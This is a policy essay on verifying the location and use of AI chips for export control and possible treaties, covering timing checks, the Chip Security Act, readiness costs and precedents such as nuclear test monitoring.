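Nobody appears to have published an accuracy figure for Fleet Intelligence. Most published trials of timing-based location checks were done on ordinary internet servers. In 2006 Bamba Gueye and colleagues tested a method that estimates a machine's location by combining delays from many servers at known places. Its median error was under 25 km in Western Europe, where the reference servers were close together, and under 100 km in the United States.

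In 2018, Zachary Weinberg and colleagues tested timing on a harder case, computers whose operators might have a reason to misstate their location. They timed replies from 2,269 proxy servers, which customers rent to appear to be in another country, and compared the results with the advertised locations. A third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and for another third the measurements were inconclusive. Commercial databases that map internet addresses to places had tended to agree with the operators. Timing can therefore expose false claims that address records miss, but it leaves many doubtful cases, particularly between neighbouring countries.

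A regulator who only wants to show that a chip is not in China has an easier task, because the speed-of-light limit is enough. Even an owner who rents a direct fibre line cannot exceed that limit. The table applies it to servers in three cities.

| Server in | Approximate distance to mainland China or Hainan | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 13 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 5 milliseconds |
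| Taipei | 200 km | 1.3 milliseconds |

The time the chip takes to sign its reply also counts toward the limit. Suppose signing takes 4 milliseconds and the network adds 2. A chip in Singapore or just across the border in Malaysia would pass comfortably, a chip in Bangkok would narrowly fail, and a chip in Taipei could not pass. The regulator could subtract the signing time, but only if it was sure that no chip could sign faster. So the check works best in Malaysia and Singapore, which helps because much of the suspected smuggling runs through them.

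An owner can still defeat a strict limit by extracting a chip's key and leaving it in a machine in Singapore while the chip goes to China. Nobody has reported this, and smugglers have had cheaper options. In a case that American prosecutors filed in March 2026, the defendants allegedly used replica servers to fool inspectors. Requiring each chip to sign a message would clearly work better here than having an inspector count servers, because a replica would not hold the key and would fail the check.

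Another case shows the weakness of internet addresses as evidence of a chip's location. On 22 October Lava, an Israeli security company, said it had found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at addresses registered in China, including 32 B300s, which the United States does not allow Chinese companies to buy. Lava warned that a proxy or tunnel could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China and that the finding did not establish an export violation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*.

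Lava found the GPUs because their operators had left an Nvidia monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter, open to the internet without a password. Two weeks earlier, Lava had disclosed a flaw that let outsiders crash the tool, and Nvidia fixed it. Fleet Intelligence is a separate product, though its agent uses Nvidia's related DCGM software. Still, the episode supports opponents' argument that monitoring creates new openings for attackers.

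### Chips that do not answer

A chip cannot reply if it is switched off, in a warehouse, in transit, under repair, or in a building whose network has failed. Smuggled chips will usually not reply either, since the smuggler can remove the agent. A missing reply is therefore usually only weak evidence of smuggling.

Suppose a regulator checked the 100,000 covered GPUs on one day, and smugglers had diverted 500 of them, or 0.5%, the upper limit that Nvidia gives for diversion in recent court cases. If none of the diverted chips responded, and 1% of the others (995 chips) also failed to respond for innocent reasons, only a third of the silent chips would be smuggled. If the regulator waited a month, and only 0.05% of the other chips were still silent, about 91% of the silent chips would be smuggled.

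Waiting makes the alarm more reliable but gives smugglers more time. In the March case, prosecutors allege that about $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. A regulator who waited a month would have found out after the last shipment had left. Under a sensible rule, the regulator would probably ask the owner for an explanation within days and send an inspector only if the silence continued or involved a whole shipment.

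The regulator also needs a list of the chips that should reply, because without one it may not notice a chip that never enrols. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes an example. Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte's sales records showed where the servers should have been, but journalists were the ones who discovered that they were not there.

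Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracked the location of its in-house AI chips for security purposes. This is the easiest case for tracking because Google owns the chips, the buildings they are in and the network between them, and has no reason to evade its own tracking. Its experience suggests that tracking works at scale, but provides very little evidence about whether it would work on owners who want to hide their chips.

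### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to turn such checks into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The committee's text is looser than the location-tracking requirement that several news reports describe. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reads this as letting the Commerce Department choose among several methods, of which timing is only one. The quoted wording supports that reading, and the department could apparently satisfy the law without using any feature in a chip.

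The committee also lengthened the deadlines.

| Step | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Must, if it finds them appropriate | May, within two years of the assessment |

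If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027, and any stronger ones could come as late as the end of 2030. Commerce would have a year, up from 180 days, to write the rule on reporting failed checks and tampering. The Act would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty, and opponents would object to it for much the same reason.

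The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

In July senators moved to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. One is the Chip Security Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The others would give Congress more control over chip sales and press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November negotiators circulated revised chip language, and House leaders of both parties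 supported adding restrictions.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act was not law as of that day. The head of one advocacy group told Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that at least a couple of the measures had up to a 65% chance of passing, but this is an interested party's guess and is not specific to this Act. A year earlier, a different chip-export bill dropped out of the final defence bill after Huang met Trump.

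Opponents also have a precedent in satellite exports. A former congressman writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that he voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of those rules. The parallel is imperfect because the 1998 law restricted the sale itself, while a location check mainly adds a duty after the sale. But the satellite case shows that buyers may leave over paperwork as well as fear of a shutdown.

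### What smuggling control does not test

All of this experience concerns where chips are. Export officials have not needed to know how much computation a chip performs, and they have not asked to switch any off. The experience therefore gives no evidence on whether a meter can withstand tampering by the chip's owner, or whether a licence system would keep working through a week of network faults. A pause or a treaty would rely most on metering and licensing.

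Checking a chip's location is already not enough, even for export control. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to such companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Nvidia had also asked its customers to rent no more than half of their capacity to Chinese clients. A location check cannot test compliance with either limit, so regulators will have to rely on cloud companies' customer records or ask for features that look at workloads.

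Location checks also did not bring looser export controls to the countries that use them. A House Rules Committee draft of the Chip Security Act suggested that security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partners. But less than two weeks after Nvidia's requirement for Southeast Asia became public, the new rule imposed licences on advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Commerce had presumably drafted the rule before the requirement became public, and 100,000 GPUs was too small a base to reassure anyone, but buyers do not yet have an example of location reporting leading to easier access.

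### What a pilot should measure

Nvidia has published the number of GPUs covered, which shows that the software can run on many machines. An independent body could run a pilot to find out how well the check works. If the Act passes, Commerce will have a year before the first deadline, which is enough time for a six-month trial with willing data centres.

The rate of false alarms matters most, because it determines how many honest companies end up in government files. For every chip that fails to reply, the organisers should record the cause and how long it took to find. They should spread the test over many sites, since one broken network link can stop every chip in a building from replying. Twenty sites with 500 chips each would reveal far more about false alarms than one site with 10,000. Some of the sites should be in places such as Bangkok and Taipei, where the time limits are tight.

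The software is free, but operators must pay the staff who install it and answer alarms, and bear the cost of any computing time lost to it. If 1% of a 100,000-chip fleet failed a weekly check and each failure took an hour to explain, operators would need about 25 full-time employees just to explain failures. If most failures came in batches with a single cause, a few phone calls might be enough. Small operators would probably pay more per chip, so the results should list their costs separately.

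To test tamper detection, the organisers should hire people to cheat. These testers could remove the agent, feed it false readings, or move some chips abroad with the owner's permission and leave replicas behind. The organisers could also give them the secret key of one test chip, to see whether the system detects two machines replying with the same identity. The useful results are the proportion of attempts detected and how many days detection took. Undetected attacks are also worth publishing, once the maker has had time to fix the flaw.

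The fourth measure is time to activate, from the day an authority gives the order until 50%, 90% and 99% of the chips reply correctly. The last few per cent will probably take longest and matter most to a treaty, since a government that meant to cheat would put its hidden chips among them. Nvidia could start measuring this now by setting a start date for the neoclouds and publishing how many GPUs had enrolled each week. So far it has enrolled more than 100,000 in about a year, nearly all of them while enrolment was voluntary.

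The organizers of a pilot could also ask buyers whether the check would change which chips they ordered, although their later orders would be better evidence. Meters would need a separate trial once somebody builds one. A developer would train a model of known size, and inspectors would compare the meter's total with the developer's job records.

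## What unused preparation costs and how far to take it

A trial of location checks needs little more than staff time, but trying out a tamper-proof meter or off-switch would first mean paying engineers to design and build one. If no crisis or treaty ever required the device, most of that money would be lost.

### What readiness costs

Research is probably the cheapest part. The Institute for Progress paper *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (August 2025) estimates that developing FlexHEG into a mature prototype would take three years and about $30 million. Chipmakers could then develop the prototype to open standards. The paper's author helped design FlexHEG and may be optimistic. The estimate excludes what chipmakers would spend afterwards, and nobody has published a figure for that.

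Equipment could use up much of the budget. Fist and colleagues note that one modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions, so they want AI companies and cloud providers to donate hardware. If chip designers don't cooperate, O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. FPGAs are a cheap way to test logic, but they give off much less heat than an AI chip, so they would be of little use for testing whether a sealed enclosure could be cooled.

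The cost of chip area depends on how one counts it. Petrie's off-switch would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. If the silicon in a chip costs $400, that is $2 per chip. But if the chipmaker would otherwise have filled the space with computing circuits, the chip might lose half a percent of its performance, which is worth $150 on a $30,000 chip. For a million chips, the cost is $2 million by the first method and $150 million by the second.

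Nobody has measured how much a governance feature slows an AI chip. The nearest evidence is *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), in which Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that Nvidia's confidential computing slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the GPU. A guarantee processor would also have to handle the much heavier traffic between GPUs during training, so it could slow the chip more.

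O'Gara and colleagues warn that tamper-detecting enclosures could interrupt training with false alarms, and that sealed enclosures would stop owners from repairing faulty chips. If each chip's enclosure had a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about three a day. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $30 million a year, as much as the whole research programme would cost.

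Specialists may be scarcer than money. Fist and colleagues put the number of people working on AI verification at "barely 50" by some optimistic measures, about half the upper limit that advocates of waiting give. A budget of $10 million a year would pay for 25 engineers at $400,000 each, including overheads, so the programme would have to take half the field or recruit from elsewhere. The obvious recruits are the hardware-security engineers who protect AI models from theft, but their work is far from finished, and no commercial AI data centre comes close to the highest security level in RAND's guidelines. Verification can also conflict with security, because some verification tools give hackers and disloyal employees more to exploit.

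A dormant feature also needs upkeep. When chipmakers release a new generation that fixes the last one's flaws, attackers have to start again, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, but so do the defenders' testers. There is no published figure for the cost of this repeated testing, but a team of 20 engineers at $400,000 each a year would cost $80 million over ten years, more than twice the proposed research budget.

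The features might earn back some of their cost in ordinary times. The Institute for Progress expects developers to use them to prove that a model passed a safety test without handing the model over, and to protect models from theft. It compares them to the odometer, which made people more willing to buy used cars because sellers could prove how far a car had travelled. The comparison fits features that report information, but buyers would not pay extra for features that let somebody else shut down their chips. The essay also concedes that companies are unlikely to develop the technology on their own, so commercial demand is probably modest.

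### A monitoring network without a treaty

The closest precedent for building verification in advance is the network that detects nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

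The signatories built the network anyway. About nine in ten of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are now working. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive material. Construction cost roughly $1 billion, and the organisation in Vienna that runs the network spends about $130 million a year. At that rate, running costs exceed construction costs after about eight years.

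The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. It also has civilian uses. Tsunami warning centres began receiving its data after the Indian Ocean disaster of 2004. In 2011 its stations tracked radioactive material from the Fukushima accident, and in 2017 its underwater microphones helped searchers narrow the area where an Argentine submarine had sunk. Biologists use the same recordings to study whales.

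Fist and colleagues cite an earlier American programme, Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. It too had unplanned uses. Its satellites, built to detect gamma rays from nuclear explosions, discovered gamma-ray bursts from deep space, and seismographs it funded helped geologists map the plates of the Earth's crust.

No country can demand an on-site inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty until the treaty takes effect, so that part of the system has never been used. The treaty's organisation runs practice inspections instead. In 2014 it sent inspectors to Jordan to search about 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an imaginary explosion. Governance features in chips would need similar exercises, and the budget for those features would have to cover them.

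The precedent supports preparation in some respects, but good monitoring did not bring the treaty into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and the network's later successes have not changed that. Chip features would also depend much more on the cooperation of the monitored countries than the network does. A seismometer in Japan can record an explosion in North Korea without North Korea's consent, but a chip's owner can unplug the chip.

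The civilian uses came from sensors that measure something many people care about. Attestation might pay for itself in the same way, because cloud customers, regulators and treaty inspectors all want to know which software a chip is running. An off-switch has no obvious everyday use other than disabling stolen chips.

### Vaccine factories on standby

In 2012 the US government funded three centres that would be ready to make vaccines in a pandemic, at an initial cost of about $400 million. One was Emergent BioSolutions' factory in Baltimore. When COVID-19 arrived, the government placed a $628 million order with Emergent, mainly to reserve space there.

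In early 2021 the company discovered that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, which the factory was making at the same time. The mistake ruined up to 15 million doses. The Food and Drug Administration halted production for more than three months. The government ended the contract that November, and congressional investigators later calculated that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had gone to waste.

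The factory had little experience of large-scale production, and an inspector had reported gaps in staff training in April 2020. Another centre, in North Carolina, makes seasonal flu vaccine every year, which keeps its staff in practice, but its equipment suited flu and it played little part in supplying COVID-19 vaccines. A standby factory could therefore fail because nobody had used it enough or because it was ready for the wrong disease, and dormant chip features could fail in similar ways.

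Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the sequence was published. The previous record was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme, had a budget of about $18 billion and paid for large trials and manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

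But much of the science was older. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, so that the immune system would not attack it. By 2017 another group, studying a related virus called MERS, had worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape. Lalani and colleagues calculated in the *BMJ* in 2023 that the US government had spent $337 million on relevant research before the pandemic, and $31.6 billion after it began on developing, making and buying the messenger-RNA vaccines.

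Advocates of waiting for a crisis can point to the $31.6 billion, which achieved in months what normally takes years. But the $337 million supports building early, because it was about 1% of the total and no amount of money in 2020 could have replaced the fifteen years of work since Karikó and Weissman's paper. Luck also mattered, because the new virus belonged to a family scientists had studied since the 2003 SARS outbreak. Decades of research on HIV, by contrast, have still not produced a vaccine.

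For chips, the equivalent of the early research would be published designs, attempts to break them, and people who know why the attempts succeeded. All of these would be useful for many different rules. Dormant circuits are more like the Baltimore factory, because somebody has to choose the product in advance and keep the staff in practice. Fist and colleagues still want Congress to pay for standby vaccine factories, but steadily, which would at least help keep staff in practice.

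### A ladder of preparation

A government or chipmaker can stop preparing at several points between doing nothing and requiring the feature everywhere. The costs and times below are rough judgements, based on published figures where they exist. The times are cumulative and apply to a feature that needs new circuits.

| Stage | Rough cost | Lead time removed so far | Reversible? | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
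| Paper designs | $1–5 million | A few months | Yes | Specialists refine ideas that would fail in practice |
| Prototypes that independent testers attack | $30–100 million | One to two years | Mostly, but the knowledge remains | A working off-switch makes a law requiring one more likely |
| Open standards | A few million dollars a year | Two to three years | Yes, until companies build to them | Industry settles on the wrong design |
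| Circuits shipped switched off | Over $100 million per million chips, if performance falls by half a percent | Nearly all, leaving activation | Only as owners retire chips, unless a fuse can disable the feature | A thief or a government activates it |
| Voluntary use | Mostly owners' staff time | All, for owners who take part | Yes | The chipmaker turns it into a condition of sale |
| Mandatory use | Compliance staff and lost sales | All, for chips under the rule | The law is, but lost customers may not return | Officials find other uses for it |

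Most of the time savings come from shipping the circuits, because that is the only stage that shortens the years needed to replace old chips. It is also much more expensive than the earlier stages and harder to reverse. The prototype looks like a better investment. In the staged calculation, the value needed to justify building it was a sixth of the value needed to justify the full feature.

Features don't always pass through the stages in order. Nvidia offered its location software to customers, and then required some of them to use it, before anyone had published an independent attempt to defeat it. A government that wanted to follow the stages in order would start by paying for the tests of location checks that were skipped.

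Proponents of building early differ on how far to go. O'Gara and colleagues would stop at prototypes and tests of existing components, while CNAS would go on to make the features mandatory on exported data-centre chips.

People who would wait for a crisis don't object in principle to any stage of preparation, but they are reluctant to spend specialists' time on it. They would accept paper designs now, and a prototype if its builders came from outside the field, perhaps through the prizes they suggest for attracting experts. They would leave new circuits until an interim deal was in place.

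Opponents' answers depend on the feature. Nvidia itself offers voluntary monitoring, so many opponents could probably accept a published, well-tested location check that owners were free to refuse. Those who fear the capability itself would not want anybody to build an off-switch, even in a laboratory.

Most people in all three groups could therefore support work on features that only report, such as letting the public try to break prototypes and setting open standards for chip identity and attestation. For features that disable chips, they agree on little beyond paper designs. They disagree most about shipping dormant off-switches, because one side sees the years this would save as the whole benefit and the other sees them as the danger.

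The early stages may be enough for some agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would need major investment in new verification infrastructure. A government unsure how far to go could first decide which kind of agreement it might want.

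### Who is paying for it now

The published sums for governance hardware are small.

| Source of money | Amount | Date or status |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals | $2–10 million | Planned awards |
| FlexHEG projects | About $4 million | Early prototype in November 2024 |
| Institute for Progress' research programme | About $30 million over three years | Proposed in August 2025 |
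| Fist and colleagues' shared test cluster | Tens of millions of dollars | Proposed in autumn 2026 |
| Nvidia's computing for British AI safety research | $250 million over five years | Announced in October 2026, not for chip verification |

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* covers designs, prototypes, tamper-proof enclosures for existing chips, and attempts to break security hardware. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives priority to projects that could be in use within one to five years through firmware updates or additions to existing chips. If funders keep that preference, designs like Petrie's, which need new circuits, will need funding from other sources.

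The entire proposed FlexHEG programme would cost less than one year of Nvidia's planned support for research on the safety of AI agents. Nvidia will provide $50 million of computing a year, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. Providing computer time costs Nvidia less than giving the same amount in cash, however.

The most detailed current plan comes from Fist and colleagues, who apply five tests to any policy they recommend. The policy should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or useful even if the danger never comes. It should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. Research and testing pass these tests much more easily than dormant off-switches,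 which would probably fail the last one.

They propose a consortium of AI companies, philanthropists and the government, co-led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would set goals, award grants, run shared test clusters and offer prizes. One precedent is the ZPrize, an industry-funded contest to speed up a kind of cryptographic proof that could show which AI model produced an answer without revealing the model. The contest paid out more than $4 million, and the winning entries made such proofs between 2.3 and 11.3 times faster on average, depending on the category. The proofs are still far too slow for large AI models.

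The consortium would also run a contest in which each team receives a cluster drawing less than a megawatt and signs mock agreements with the others, such as a promise to run finished models but not train new ones. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This would produce the evidence the field most lacks, because most of today's figures come from tests in which nobody was trying to cheat. Fist and colleagues accept that no contest can match what a major state's hackers would attempt against a real treaty.

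After the contest, they would build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. Nobody has published a price for one. The nearest figures are RAND's estimates for a data centre that protects AI models from theft: $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a version a large company could use. They also want DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a prototype programme modelled on Vela. The National Science Foundation could fund the basic science from the $1.5 billion it has set aside over ten years for a new type of laboratory, though researchers in many other fields will want that money.

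Fist and colleagues admit that American government involvement might make other countries trust the technology less, but they think speed matters more than international support. Putting speed first makes sense for domestic rules and for agreements among American companies. For a treaty with China it looks like a mistake, because mutual trust may take longer to build than the hardware. Cheaper joint work is already possible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, draws lessons from past cooperation between the two countries. Rival governments could write a shared specification for almost nothing while the design is still on paper.

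### When to go further

Paper designs and prototypes of reporting features are cheap and nobody has to install them, so work on them need not wait for a trigger. A foundation or DARPA could fund them now. A prototype off-switch deserves more caution. Its funder should at least publish in advance who may see the design and what would happen to it if the project ended.

The prototype should pass a test before it leads to a standard, and the organisers should set the test's terms in advance. They might give independent testers $5 million, six months and 100 chips, and require the design's developers to detect 95% of the testers' attempts to falsify a reading. In the United States, NIST, the standards agency that contains CAISI, could decide whether the prototype passed, ideally together with its counterparts abroad. Chipmakers should take part, but they shouldn't have the final say on their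 own products.

Legislators should decide whether chips ship with these circuits, because the public bears much of the risk. Before a location check or a meter ships, Congress could require a published standard, a successful trial and legal limits on who sees the data. A disabling feature should also wait until governments agree on who holds the keys.

A signature alone is weak evidence that such an agreement will work. In September 2026 the American negotiator Scott Bessent and his Chinese counterpart He Lifeng discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents. By 16 November the channel was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). If two governments can't yet run a hotline, they are not ready to share control of an off-switch. A better condition would be a year in which both sides had exchanged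 declarations and let each other check some of them.

Scher and colleagues sketch a similar sequence as one possible path. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, limited disclosures about chips, and early research on verification. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before very large training runs. They would negotiate verified limits only after that. The draft treaty mentions, but does not include, switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's large clusters if it left the agreement. In a sequence like this, such switches belong at the end.

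Forecasts that danger will come sooner are less clearly a reason to go further. New circuits would come too late for a danger in 2027, so only forecasts of danger in the early or mid-2030s justify them. Lifland's median moved by three years within three months, so a government should wait until several independent groups agree and their dates have held for at least two updates. Waiting six months would delay the circuits by about six months, a small part of their lead time.

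Governments also need rules for removing dormant features. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years to review their treaty. A dormant feature needs more frequent checks, so Congress could require an annual drill on a random sample of chips and publish the results. If a feature failed the drill two years in a row, or if its testing budget lapsed, chipmakers would have to leave it out of their next generation of chips and permanently disable it in those already sold.
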